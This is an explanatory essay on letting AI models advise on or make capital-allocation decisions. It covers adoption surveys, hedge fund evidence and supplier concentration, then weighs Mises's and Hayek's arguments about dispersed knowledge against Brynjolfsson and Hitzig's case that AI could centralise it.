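# Delegating capital allocation to AI and the loss of dispersed human judgment

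## What does it mean to let AI allocate capital, and how far has it gone?

Capital allocation means deciding which companies, borrowers or projects receive investment money, and how much. Most people who supply the money take no part in the decision. For example, a nurse might pay $400 a month into a workplace pension. Part of that money could help a large chipmaker build another factory, and part could help a regional manufacturer replace its old presses. At present, a long chain of people judges how much each firm should get.

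The nurse's employer chose the pension provider. The provider's investment committee, usually with a consultant's advice, decided how much to put into shares, bonds and other holdings. If the provider has hired a stock-picking manager, that manager buys the chipmaker's shares after analysts have read its accounts, talked to its customers and argued about how long demand will last. The manufacturer is probably too small for the stock exchange, so it borrows from a bank, where a loan officer who has walked round the plant and known the owner for years judges whether the firm will repay. The nurse's money may reach the manufacturer only indirectly, for instance through bonds that the bank has sold to the pension fund. A dozen people might help decide where the $400 goes, each of whom knows something the others don't.

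AI models can now help with nearly all of these jobs, and in some cases do them outright.

### How savings reach firms

A company that sells new shares receives cash for them. But nearly all share trading is between investors. When the pension fund buys the chipmaker's shares on an exchange, the money goes to the seller rather than the chipmaker. The trade still matters to the chipmaker because it moves the share price, which changes what the company can afford to do.

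Suppose a company with 10 million shares needs $50 million for a factory. At $50 a share, it issues one million new shares, and the existing owners give up about 9% of the firm. At $25, it has to issue two million, and they give up about 17%. The factory may be worth building at the higher share price but not at the lower one. Managers watch the price for other reasons too. Their pay often depends on it, they can use shares to buy other companies, and a fall just after they announce a plan suggests that outsiders think badly of it. Investors therefore influence what a company builds without voting on it, and when they misjudge the company, it tends to build too much or too little.

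Lenders, by contrast, decide on each borrower separately, and if they all turn down a sound firm, no market price shows that they were wrong. Venture capital funds, which pool money from pension funds, endowments and rich individuals, back young companies with hardly any accounts to study. The partners expect most of these bets to fail and rely heavily on their judgment of the founders. Large, established firms fund much of their investment from their own profits. Head office divides the money between divisions, so outsiders judge the company as a whole but seldom the individual project.

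### Four degrees of delegation

Delegation, in what follows, means letting a model advise on, screen for or make an allocation decision that a person would otherwise have made. How much authority passes to the model varies a great deal:

1. The model supplies information. An investor asks how much debt a company has, or how two funds differ, and then decides as before.
2. The model screens candidates. A fund's model cuts 4,000 listed companies down to 40, or a bank's model weeds out loan applications, and people choose among what is left.
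3. The model decides within limits. People set a budget, a maximum trade or a list of permitted investments, and the model buys and sells without asking about each purchase.
4. The model decides alone. Nobody reviews its choices, and the owner's only remaining power is to switch it off or take the money out.

Screening matters more than it may seem to, because the manager has the final say over only the 40 companies that pass, and nobody has looked at the other 3,960. If a model screens out the manufacturer with the old presses, the effect on the manufacturer is the same as if the model had refused the loan.

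It can also be hard to tell whether an AI is advising or deciding. In late September 2026 Robinhood, a US brokerage popular with small investors, began offering trading agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers. According to Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, a customer picks a model and gives it instructions in plain English, such as to buy $200 of Ford stock or to look for opportunities overnight. The agent trades from its own account, and the customer can cap the size of its trades. Roberts says customers can choose to approve each trade, whereas 卜, in *睡着觉也能炒股？*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that Robinhood turns approval on by default. The customer formally makes every decision if approval is on, while the agent otherwise decides within limits. In practice the difference may be small, because customers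 may approve trades without reading them, as people often do with cookie notices.

### Four kinds of machine

People use "AI" for several different ways of investing by machine. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report for the European Union body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole, uses the term for everything from fixed algorithms to AI agents. Distinguishing these methods helps with questions about knowledge, because the judgment comes from a different source in each.

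A rule-based trading program follows a rule written by a person, such as "sell if the price falls 3% in ten minutes". The computer applies the rule quickly and consistently, but the judgment is the programmer's. A machine-learning fund uses a program that infers patterns from past data, and trades on its predictions. People still choose the data and the target, though they may be unable to explain a given trade. An index fund holds every security in a published list in fixed proportions, without judging any of them. It doesn't need AI, but it is included here because it is the largest existing case of investors no longer judging individual companies.

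The newest systems are agents built on large language models (LLMs). An LLM is an AI model trained on vast amounts of text that answers questions and, as an agent, can take actions such as placing trades. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design as a loop in which the agent takes in market information, stores what has happened before, reasons about what to do, trades, and adjusts to the result. Unlike older machine-learning funds, an LLM agent can read a news story or a chief executive's letter, and it gives its reasons in words, though these may not be the actual reasons for the trade.

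Cecchetti and colleagues also point out that a traditional algorithm gives the same answer every time it runs on the same problem, while an LLM can answer the same question differently on different occasions. If two investors put the same question to the same model and get different answers, both answers draw on the same knowledge and differ only by random noise. Two loan officers who disagree about a manufacturer, by contrast, have usually noticed different things about it.

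### How many investors consult AI

The largest figures for AI use come from surveys of investors. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, cites recent surveys in which 54 to 70 percent of investors had used AI to obtain investment information or support a financial decision. The paper's own trading data show users of an AI assistant shifting towards index funds. SoFi, which runs a brokerage, surveyed 1,000 US adults for its *AI investing survey 2026* (2026) and found that 75 percent of the investors among them take investing questions to AI. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, cite industry surveys in which over half of US and UK adults had used an LLM for personal financial guidance of any kind, and they note that this may already exceed the share who consult a human adviser.

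A survey by the fund manager Fidelity International found a much lower figure, with only 23% of UK retail investors (people who invest their own money) using generative AI to help with investment decisions, according to International Adviser's *One in four UK retail investors uses AI to inform financial decisions*. In the same survey, 40% used an adviser or wealth manager. AI use was 36% among investors under 35 and 5% among those over 55. The gap between 23% and 75% presumably reflects both the different countries and the different wording, since people can ask a chatbot an investing question without using it to support a decision.

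These surveys mostly measure the use of AI to supply information, the mildest of the four degrees. *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information* (Blankespoor, Croom and Grant, 2024) surveyed 2,175 retail investors and found that nearly half already used generative AI, chiefly to gather and interpret information. *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ecker, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked at behaviour directly, in 1.7 million stock-related queries that users put to a large Chinese AI platform in the first half of 2024. Queries rose around the dates when companies published news, as one would expect if people were using the tool to help them read it.

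SoFi's survey offers some evidence of heavier reliance on AI. Of the investors who use AI, 86% said they had made at least one investing decision based on what it told them, or roughly 65% of all investors in the sample. Yet 74% of investors said they always or often check AI's information elsewhere before acting. Someone who asks a chatbot to compare two funds, looks up the fees on the providers' websites and buys the cheaper one counts as an AI user in every one of these surveys, though she has delegated very little. If she had instead asked the chatbot which two funds to consider, it would have screened out thousands of others for her, and her survey answers would be the same.

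Keeping the authority to decide doesn't guarantee independent judgment, either. If a million investors read the same model's summary of a company before making up their own minds, they may well make the same mistake. So the adoption figures overstate how much decision-making people have delegated to AI, but they could be a fair guide to how many people now share a source.

### How much money the models control

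The numbers are smaller when we count only AI that has the authority to decide. Roberts reports that over 150,000 Robinhood customers, about half a percent of the total, had opened accounts for agents by late September 2026, using a more technical version of the tool from the spring. He also reports that agents were transacting on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. That would be about 200 transactions per account per day, so the count may well include actions other than completed trades.

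Professional funds have a longer record. NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026) summarises a working paper by the economists Shuang Chen, Clemens Sialm and David Xu, who tried to separate funds in which AI takes part in investment decisions from firms that use it for research support or office work. They had an LLM sort more than 116,000 regulatory filings by US investment advisers according to the role of AI, which ranged from directly driving decisions to appearing only in a risk warning. Among 7,896 US hedge funds (lightly regulated funds for wealthy and institutional investors), they labelled a fund AI-driven only if its strategy description explicitly mentioned AI techniques for prediction and trading signals. These funds made up about 2.7% of the hedge funds in the sample in 2023 and held about $12 billion in 2024. The count would miss any fund that uses AI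 but doesn't disclose it.

These funds did well, at least for a time. Firms good enough to build AI funds might be good at everything, so the three economists compared each AI-driven fund with "sibling" funds that the same adviser ran without AI. The AI-driven funds outperformed their siblings by about 35 basis points (0.35 percentage points) a month, or a little over 4 percentage points a year, which is a lot in this business. Their lead over non-AI funds in general was about 50 basis points a month before 2017 and statistically indistinguishable from zero afterward. Early adopters lost their edge too. A natural explanation is that rivals caught up and competed the profits away, as usually happens to a successful trading strategy, though the fade alone can't establish that.

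The study's AI-driven funds were not crowding into the same trades, as they might if AI made investors think alike. The average correlation between the returns of two AI-driven funds was 0.021, compared with 0.124 for two non-AI funds, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 would mean moving in lockstep. This may not hold for other uses of AI, though. The AI-driven funds held mostly liquid instruments under broad macroeconomic strategies, which is very different from deciding whether to finance a regional manufacturer's presses. Hedge funds also have a strong incentive to build models their rivals don't have, while Robinhood customers pick one from a short menu.

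LLM agents have much less of a track record. Xia and colleagues reviewed 185 studies published up to September 2026 and found 80 that tested systems that issue actual trading instructions, whether on past data, in simulation or in live markets. Only 47 of the 80 reported explicit trading costs, so many of the published profits might disappear once those costs are included. In *The downside of AI for investment analysis*, Klement (2026) judged in late November that AI-driven investing had not yet taken a major share of market activity, which is consistent with these figures.

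The evidence on banking is less clear. A European Central Bank (ECB) study of November 2026 found that banks and asset managers increasingly use AI for credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). Credit scoring and portfolio management are allocation decisions, or close to them, but fraud detection isn't, so a bank that uses AI may not use it in lending decisions. The closest figure for budgets inside companies is that about 20% of EU enterprises used at least one AI technology in 2025, which is even less specific because it covers use for any purpose.

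### How few suppliers there are

Robinhood's 29 million customers can choose between several models, but all the models come from OpenAI or Anthropic. The assistant that Baldinger studied also depends on two companies, since it runs on OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Choukhmane and colleagues found that ChatGPT is the model people use most often for financial advice. The ECB study describes a concentrated group of model and cloud providers for finance as a whole, and the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns of "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" among private firms and public authorities generally.

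Regulators worry about this for two reasons, which Cecchetti and colleagues list separately. The first is that if many institutions depend on one supplier, its failure can stop all of them at once, a serious problem that power grids also face. The second is that institutions using similar models take similar positions, which can do harm even when every model runs as designed. If the models share a blind spot about small manufacturers, those firms go without money everywhere, and there is no dissenting lender to show what the others missed.

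Delegation to AI need not produce that outcome, as the hedge funds show, and a model that has processed every set of accounts in the country can use information that no loan officer has. When the judgments of a few models replace those of many people who each know something different, it is an open question which knowledge stops reaching the decision, how much that knowledge was worth, and whether what the models add makes up for it.

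## What do scattered investors know that a central decision-maker does not?

From 1920 into the 1940s, economists argued about a more extreme case, in which a single authority decides where all of a country's capital goes. Most current arguments about the knowledge that could be lost when machines make investment decisions come from this dispute, known as the socialist calculation debate, or from work that grew out of it.

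### The socialist calculation debate

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises began the debate with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). He granted that citizens of an imaginary socialist state could use money and swap consumer goods, and that its officials could know exactly which goods people wanted most. But the state owned every factory, machine and raw material, so nobody bought or sold them and they had no market prices.

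Mises asked how such a state would decide whether to build a railway. The line would make some goods cheaper to move but would use up iron, coal, machinery and labour. Engineers could list all of this in tonnes and hours, but nobody can subtract hours of labour from tonnes of iron. Where people trade these things, each has a price in money, so the builder can check whether the savings exceed the cost. Prices also reflect what others could do with the same materials, so a firm that can't make a profit at the going price of steel learns that others have a better use for it.

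The economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a state could have prices without private owners. Friedman, in *Ronald Coase, Abba Lerner, and the Calculation Controversy*, considers their scheme the most interesting socialist response. Under the scheme, a planning board proposes prices, and the managers of government-owned firms pick the cheapest method of production and expand until one more unit would cost as much to make as it sells for. If steel runs short, the board raises the price, and if steel piles up unsold, the board lowers it. In the 1960s Lange added that a computer could now solve the equations in under a second, without trial and error.

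According to Jacek Kochanowicz's introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay, Lange also thought long-term investment would be less wasteful under planning because it wouldn't follow every swing of opinion about the future, though he accepted that markets might guide short-term production properly.

Mises thought Lange's plan imitated capitalist managers but overlooked investors. In *The Impossibility of Economic Calculation under Socialism*, a chapter of his 1949 book *Human Action*, he pointed out that managers run plants that already exist, while investors, lenders and speculators decide which industries should grow or shrink by founding companies, trading shares, and granting or withdrawing credit. He thought a state could tell its managers to behave like capitalist managers, but officials told to play at being investors wouldn't get the same results, because real investors "expose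 their own wealth".

### Knowledge of time and place

Friedrich Hayek, the other Austrian in the debate, made a different objection in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that no one mind has all the information needed to find the best use of a country's resources, though if one did, the problem would be a matter of pure logic. The relevant facts are scattered among separate people in incomplete and often contradictory pieces, so the practical question is which arrangement makes the fullest use of what they know.

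Hayek accepted that a body of well-chosen experts might have the best command of scientific knowledge, but he was more interested in local knowledge, which he called "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place." His everyday examples include someone who knows of a machine that isn't fully used, someone who knows of a surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supply, and a shipper who makes a living by filling the empty holds of tramp steamers. Others benefit from this knowledge only if the people on the spot who hold it make the decision or actively help to make it.

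Investors can't easily report what they know to a central decision-maker, partly because it keeps changing. Hayek stressed that economic problems arise from change, and a business copes by making small adjustments every day to things nobody knew the day before. Compiling statistics also means ignoring small differences. Two metal-stamping firms with $9 million in sales and the same debts may look identical in a bank's database, even though one has a foreman who can keep old presses running and the other's foreman has just resigned. Hayek therefore concluded that the decision had to stay with the "man on the spot".

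That person, however, knows very little about the rest of the economy. Hayek's solution was the price system, which he illustrated with tin. Suppose someone finds a new use for tin, or a mine closes. Tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Manufacturers who use tin cut back, and some switch to substitutes. The substitutes then become more expensive, so people who use those cut back too. Hardly any of them know what made tin scarcer, and they don't need to. A can maker only has to know how much harder tin has become to get compared with other materials that would work.

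The argument therefore depends on both local people making the decisions and prices giving them a rough summary of conditions elsewhere. It also applies to borrowing. A manufacturer who sees the interest rate on a loan rise from 6% to 8% can put off the less urgent half of a project without finding out who else wanted the money.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

The problem so far has been how to use knowledge that already exists. Hayek (1937), in *Economics and knowledge*, had earlier asked how plans that people make separately come to fit together. He imagined brickmakers and plumbers preparing materials for houses while future buyers save up for them. If everyone is preparing for about the same number of houses, they can all carry out their plans. If their expectations conflict, some of them will be disappointed whatever happens.

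Hayek suggested in that essay that not everybody has to be well informed, because it is usually enough if each field has "a certain margin of people" who hold the relevant knowledge between them. He also noticed that people's plans may fit together only because some of them never learn facts that would change their minds. If every bank in a town turns down metal-stampers, and the metal-stampers have stopped applying, no expectations are disappointed and nobody finds out that the banks were wrong.

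Hayek went further in a 1968 lecture, translated as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), where he treated competition as a way to discover facts that would otherwise stay unknown or unused. It would be absurd to hold a race if we knew the winner in advance, and competition between firms is likewise worthwhile only because nobody can predict which product or method will do best.

Some of these facts don't exist until someone has to make a choice. The economist Lynne Kiesling gives an example in *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems*, an essay in the newsletter Knowledge Problem. If someone asked her out of the blue what she would pay for a can of sparkling water, she probably couldn't say. She can decide at an airport with a free drinking fountain nearby, or after a five-mile walk on a hot day, and the price she would pay may well differ. A business customer is in much the same position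 when a supplier asks what it would pay for a component that nobody makes yet.

*AI won't fix central planning*, a Cosmos Institute essay defending markets, uses the Sony Walkman as its example. Sony's co-founder Akio Morita launched it in 1979 although the company's surveys consistently found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. People seldom tell this kind of story about products that failed. But if the Walkman had failed, rivals would still have learned not to try the same thing at the same price.

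In the 1968 lecture, Hayek called the cost of discovering facts through competition considerable and accepted that we could produce more if someone could enter everybody's knowledge into a computer. He also admitted that nobody can measure how well competition finds the relevant facts, because anyone checking would already have to know them. His case rests on comparing markets with the other methods available, so it could weaken if a much better method appeared.

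### Skill and uncertainty

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher of science, observed that "we can know more than we can tell". Cyclists, for instance, can rarely explain how they keep their balance. This is tacit knowledge, meaning skill or understanding that its holder cannot fully put into words.

Cosmos Institute applies the idea to a bank manager whose client asks for more time to repay a loan. She senses that something is wrong from his posture, the rhythm of his speech and the change in him since their earlier meetings, but she experiences this as a single impression and couldn't list the cues. She therefore couldn't email her skill to head office as she could a local fact. Her impression might also be a prejudice about his accent, and neither she nor the bank could easily tell.

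Machines can sometimes learn skills that people can't explain. Polanyi argued that no amount of motoring theory could replace a driver's skill, but cars trained on examples now drive themselves. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) predicts that AI will make a growing share of both local and tacit knowledge transferable.

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight separated risk, where people know roughly how often something happens, from uncertainty, which better records can't remove because there is no set of similar cases to count. A champagne maker doesn't know which bottles will burst but knows roughly how many will, and can treat the breakages as an ordinary cost. The switch from petrol to electric motors is happening only once, so carmakers have no earlier cases to count, but someone still has to decide whether to build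 a factory that depends on the outcome. Knight thought true profit came from decisions of this kind, since a business can insure against countable risks or build them into its prices.

Two sensible investors can have all the same data and still disagree about what to build. Mises described entrepreneurs as acting on the prices they expect when they sell. Those expectations are conjectures, because no one has the data to settle them at the time of the decision.

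### One loan and four possible losses

Together, these writers identify four things that could be lost when a central decision-maker replaces many separate ones: local facts, tacit skill, rival conjectures about the future, and the test of risking one's own money. A single loan can involve all four. Suppose the regional manufacturer with the old presses makes steel brackets for cars and wants to borrow $2 million for new machines.

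The loan officer knows local facts that are missing from the manufacturer's accounts. For example, a competing plant 30 miles away is about to close, which will free up customers and trained press operators. This is widely known in town, but the bank won't use the information if it relies on a model that uses only the accounts. This looks like the easiest loss to repair, since the officer could type the news into the application if the form has room for it and she realises that it matters.

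She also has a tacit skill in judging owners. While walking round the plant, she notices that the owner answers questions about costs immediately but becomes vague about his largest customer. She has heard hundreds of owners talk about their customers, and this one makes her uneasy. If she tried to write that down, the bank would get something like "seemed evasive", which could also describe an owner who has nothing to hide but is bad at meetings.

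It is also unclear whether carmakers will still want these brackets in ten years. One bank expects electric cars to need far fewer of them. Another has read the same industry forecasts but expects the firm to move into battery housings, for which the new presses would be ideal. If each bank acts on its own conjecture, the second bank finances the presses, and within a few years both will have a much better idea of who was right. If both banks must follow one forecast and it is the pessimistic one, the firm gets no financing and nobody tests the battery idea.

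Finally, the owner might put $200,000 of his own savings into the project, a tenth of its cost. This would be informative. Suppose the presses have a one-in-five chance of making $1 million and a four-in-five chance of losing $1 million, for an average loss of $600,000. An adviser who receives 10% of any profit and bears none of the losses can expect to gain $20,000, so he has a reason to recommend the project. An owner who takes 10% of any profit or loss can expect to lose $60,000, so he would stay out unless he knew something that improved the odds.

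Mises objected to a proposal that a socialist state lend to whoever offered the highest interest rate. He argued that bidders with no property would risk nothing by promising too much, so the state would reward "audacity, carelessness, and unreasonable optimism". When people risk their own money, those who keep misjudging projects run out of money to invest, so others make the next decisions.

### Weak points in the argument

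Hayek's tin example works less well for shares. The can maker should use less tin when its price rises, whatever the cause. But if the chipmaker's share price doubles, an investor needs to know why. Its customers may have placed large orders, or other investors may have bought because the price was already rising. A share price largely reflects opinions about future income, and investors often copy one another, so the price can move a lot on very little new knowledge.

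Lange's doubts about long-term investment also have some force. Today's prices reflect today's conditions, and a large factory changes those conditions. Mises conceded that people at the turn of the century would not have built some railway lines if they had foreseen cars and aircraft. He claimed only that market prices let the builders choose sensibly given what they expected. This is a much weaker claim than saying markets foresee the future, and it seems right about the railways.

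Another problem is that few people in modern finance both judge companies and risk their own money, as the theory's scattered investor does. The nurse in the earlier example risks her own money but leaves the judging of companies to fund managers, who invest mostly other people's. Mises knew that hired directors ran large companies, and replied that successful directors owned shares or hoped to. This describes a salaried loan officer poorly. Banks also had rules long before AI, and Hayek said that inside an organisation only the knowledge of its organisers or managers can have any impact. A bank whose head office sets strict lending criteria already disregards much of what its officers know. If a model replaces those criteria, the bank may lose little, and it could even gain if the model uses more relevant information.

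### When competing firms buy the same model

The most important difference between the old debate and the present one is that the present one involves no central planner. Hayek defined central planning as directing a whole economy by one unified plan, and competition as planning by many separate people. He placed monopoly, which he described as delegating planning to organised industries, between the two. Fifty banks that license the same lending model don't quite fit any of these descriptions. Each bank owns its own money, sets its own budget, and can overrule the model or cancel the contract.

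This answers Mises's original objection. In 1920, Mises accepted that a state-owned firm can calculate within a market economy because it buys and sells at market prices. The same must be true of a bank that uses AI. Steel, presses and loans would all still have prices, so there is no reason to expect Soviet-style shortages.

Of the four losses, the case for the loss of rival conjectures is the strongest. If fifty banks take their view of the car industry from one model, they all make the same bet. They may compete fiercely on fees and speed, but they fund only one answer to the question of which industries should grow. Hayek's discovery procedure needs people to try different things. A bank could add its own data or instructions to the model, which would help to the extent that the bank has its own view. Random variation in an LLM's answers would help less, because it adds no new knowledge.

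As Hayek showed with the houses, people with conflicting expectations can't all succeed, so rival forecasts guarantee some waste, such as two factories where there is demand for one. The banks with a single forecast avoid that waste if the forecast is correct. But if it is wrong, they have financed nothing that would reveal the mistake, and they may go on believing the forecast for years.

A bank that makes a bad loan still loses money, but that loss is a much less useful test of judgment when all fifty banks use the same model. Making investors stake their own money is useful partly because it moves capital from people who judge badly to people who judge well. If the banks all make the same bad loans, they all become poorer and none has shown better judgment. The model's supplier might lose some customers, but they would first need a reason to think another model would have done better.

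Whether local facts go unused depends on the market. For a large listed company, Hayek's margin of informed people may well be enough to get those facts into the share price. If a few investors learn that the chipmaker's orders are slipping and have enough money to move the price, they can push it down by selling shares, even if everybody else follows a model. The manufacturer has no such margin. It might have three banks within reach, and the loan officer who knows about the plant closure can use that fact only if her bank lets her act on it or enter it. A bank that did let her would gain good borrowers that the other two had refused, so competition gives banks some incentive to keep using local facts. A central planner would lack that incentive because it would have no rivals.

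Competition protects a loan officer's tacit skill in the same way, but this skill is easier to lose because she can't enter it in a form. If the model screens applications before she sees them, she never meets the owners it rejects. To use her skill, a bank has to pay her to visit plants and sometimes approve loans that she supports and the model rejects. It will do this only if those loans earn more than her visits cost.

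## Could AI gather that knowledge in one place?

The bank needs its loan officer because it can use what she knows only by letting her decide. That would change if software could pick up the news about the competing plant, learn to judge owners as well as she does, and pass all of it to head office. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig make the most careful case that AI will do this. They think Hayek was right about the economy of 1945, but that his argument relied on two facts they expect AI to change: much local knowledge can't be passed on, and no single mind could process it all if it were. They assume AI that can do all the cognitive work people can, so their conclusions apply only partly to weaker systems.

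### Who should own the café?

The model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés in the same chain. Each café can belong to its manager or to headquarters. All three put in effort that a contract can't specify in advance, such as a manager learning what people in her neighbourhood like to eat, and they bargain over the proceeds afterwards.

Ownership matters because it determines what each party would have left if the bargaining broke down. A manager who owns her café could carry on alone, so what she has learned would still earn her something. If headquarters owns the café, she would leave with nothing, and because she knows this from the start, she puts in less effort. The best arrangement is the one that draws the most valuable effort from everybody.

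Suppose first that the manager can't pass on her knowledge, and that the ovens earn nothing without it. If headquarters owns the ovens, it gains no bargaining power, but she loses her fallback. Local ownership always produces more in this case, which is a formal version of Hayek's conclusion.

Now suppose AI can turn her knowledge into data that headquarters can own. The answer then depends on two numbers. The coordination multiplier, λ (lambda), is her effort's value when headquarters directs both cafés together, divided by its value when it doesn't. It is 1 if coordination adds nothing and 1.5 if coordination raises the value by half. Local autonomy, α (alpha), is the share of her effort's value that she could get without headquarters, from 0 to 1.

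Brynjolfsson and Hitzig divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a standard formula that pays each party the average of what it adds over every order in which the parties could join. It gives a weight of one sixth to what the manager's effort adds when she works with headquarters but not the other manager, and one half to what it adds when she works alone. If headquarters owns the cafés, these parts of her incentive come to λ/6 and zero. If she owns hers, they come to 1/6 and α/2. Multiplying everything by six shows that she tries harder under central ownership when

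λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always puts in more effort when it owns the cafés, so central ownership is certain to produce more whenever this condition holds. It can still produce more when the condition fails, if headquarters' extra effort is valuable enough. When α is 0.2, the result is guaranteed only if coordination makes the manager's effort more than 60% more valuable, while any gain from coordination is enough when α is zero.

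### How much headquarters can handle

A headquarters that owns ten cafés may have time to coordinate only five. If there are N managers and headquarters can handle K cafés, central ownership is certain to produce more when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With ten managers and α at 0.2, the threshold is about 2.49 if headquarters can handle five cafés and about 1.24 if it can handle all ten. At the lower capacity, five managers have given up their fallback and get no coordination in return, so the gains at the other five cafés must offset that loss.

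AI could therefore favour the centre in two ways. It makes more knowledge transferable, by digitising records and by learning skills from recordings of people at work. For example, a freight company can now use a screen to find half-empty ships like those Hayek described. AI also raises K. When Brynjolfsson and Hitzig wrote in 2025, a model could already take in hundreds of pages at once, and in some cases a couple of thousand.

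Applied to lending, the formula gives different results inside a bank and between banks. The loan officer can't lend without the bank's money, so her α is close to zero. Once head office has her knowledge, even a small gain from coordination favours taking the decision away from her. Ten independent banks can each do nearly everything alone, so their α is close to 1. If α is 1, the threshold with full capacity is about 2.22, so coordination would have to more than double the value of each bank's effort.

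So large a gain has no obvious source. Cafés save money by ordering supplies together, but deciding loans together helps less, because whether the bracket maker repays has little to do with the bakery across town. Some coordination does help, for instance to stop a bank from lending too much to car-parts firms as a group. On the whole, the model is a better argument for a bank taking discretion away from its own staff than for an economy centralizing all its lending.

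### Cookies, Walmart and the limits of the evidence

Much of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes from shops. In the 1980s the US chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a program at headquarters to tell each store when to mix dough, which varieties to promote, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Co-founder Debbi Fields said that a manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". From 1987 Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite, and managers there decided what each store would stock.

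Chains like these have taken over much of American retailing. The four largest firms' share of the market rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today. Single-location shops accounted for roughly half of retail sales and employment in 1977 and a third in 2007. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite research in which firms that invested more in information technology grew larger.

Their theory predicts this, but there are other explanations, such as big chains' ability to buy more cheaply, whoever decides what goes on the shelves. Nearly all of the change came before LLMs, so it is evidence about older computers. Shops also suit central control unusually well. Mrs. Fields knew by closing time whether it had baked too many cookies, and could adjust the next day. But a bank may need five years to learn that a loan was a mistake, and it seldom learns what became of the firms it rejected.

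Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede several limits. Machine-learning systems can fail on rare cases, where they have little data to learn from, and people often generalise better from a few examples. Communication takes time, so a rover on Mars has to make some decisions on its own. Laws may require human oversight or prevent companies from pooling data, and people may prefer a human judge or pilot. In slides for a September 2025 workshop, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treated the legal limits as more political than economic. They expect people's advantage on rare cases to shrink as models improve.

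A loan decision can wait a few seconds, so communication delays hardly matter. Rare cases matter much more, because a bank may never have seen a bracket maker try to move into battery housings. The chapter also concedes that local decisions may work better in times of turbulence, innovation or uncertainty. This matters a lot for allocating capital, since much of the job is deciding which untried products and firms to fund.

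### Data, discovery and prices

In *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem* (2025), the economist Heng-fu Zou accepts that AI strengthens the case for some kinds of planning, especially inside firms and governments. But Zou argues that Hayek's case against central planning still holds because data differ from knowledge, prediction from discovery, and simulated prices from market prices.

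Cosmos Institute points out that someone has to decide what to record. A bank might keep the transcript of a meeting with a borrower and a note of whether he repaid, but not the handshake or the pauses, so a model trained on those records can't learn from them. The bank could record more by installing cameras, but Cosmos Institute argues that the model would still be confined to categories people had chosen for it and wouldn't detect when they stopped fitting. That seems too strong a claim about every possible machine, and loan officers miss such changes too.

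Zou raises the more practical difficulty that people change what they report once they know how someone will use it. If manufacturers learn that a lending model favours firms with full order books, some will pad their order books. A loan officer who visits might notice that the factory is oddly quiet. The bank could give the model other evidence to check, such as electricity bills, but manufacturers would eventually learn about that too.

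Cosmos Institute uses a story from the economist Israel Kirzner to explain why prediction falls short of discovery. A mother with a teething child pays a travelling salesman five dollars for a toy that soothes him, then sees that it is only marbles in a clear plastic container, which she could have put together in her kitchen for less than a dollar. She had all the facts but hadn't seen the opportunity. Cosmos Institute concludes that a planner with every fact in the economy could still lack the alertness to notice such opportunities.

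The story doesn't obviously count against AI, since a model given information about the marbles and the crying child might well have suggested the toy. But it couldn't have predicted with certainty whether this child would like it before someone tried it. The same is true of the battery housings, however well a model estimates the odds.

*The Future Worth Building Is Human*, a July 2026 statement from the AI company Thinking Machines, usefully distinguishes problems that intelligence can solve alone from those it can't. AI can advance quickly without people in chess and mathematics, the company argues, because the goal is fixed and nothing is hidden. A chef or a shopkeeper has shifting goals and knowledge that outsiders can't see. This conclusion suits the company's business, since it sells models that customers can retrain on their own knowledge. But the distinction explains why we can learn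 little about lending from AI's success at proving theorems. However well a model reasons, it can't discover that the bracket maker's largest customer is about to leave if it has no information about that customer.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig could agree with all of this and reply that the knowledge won't stay hidden. So the two sides disagree mainly about how much of it a company can record at a reasonable cost and before it goes out of date. That is partly a factual question, and the answer probably differs between a listed chipmaker that publishes accounts every quarter and a small manufacturer that publishes very little.

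The argument about prices especially weakens the Walmart example. Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, argues that planning works inside a company only because there are markets outside it. Walmart plans its shelves centrally, but it buys from competing suppliers at market prices and loses customers to rivals when it plans badly. A computer could simulate a market in steel presses, but Human Progress, a website that promotes free markets, objects that simulated traders don't bear real costs for their mistakes. Simulated traders also know only what the data contains about presses.

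This is a strong reply to anyone who wants AI to replace markets. In a 2023 essay for Project Syndicate, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu considered that proposal only a superficial challenge to Hayek. He wrote that the concentration of power would be dangerous even if a planner could do all the computing that markets do. His example is the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s, when Stalin had enough information and used it to extract as much grain as possible.

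Acemoglu was more worried that markets themselves would stop using scattered knowledge. He could easily imagine a large share of humanity getting its information from the same model, with no planner involved. He argued that preventing this might take regulation, which people have long used Hayek's ideas to oppose. *AI and the upside-down world*, by the Dutch pension investor APG, raises a related fear that one dominant AI company working closely with government could bring a country close to central planning.

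### AI in local hands

If AI makes tacit knowledge easier to transfer, the knowledge can also move outward from headquarters. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's chapter, Goldfarb notes that a franchise's headquarters often holds the tacit knowledge, such as knowledge about marketing and supply chains, while local owners follow a manual. With good enough AI, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a large company does, and might not need the franchise. Similarly, a loan officer could ask a model about the whole car-parts industry and combine the answer with what she saw at the plant.

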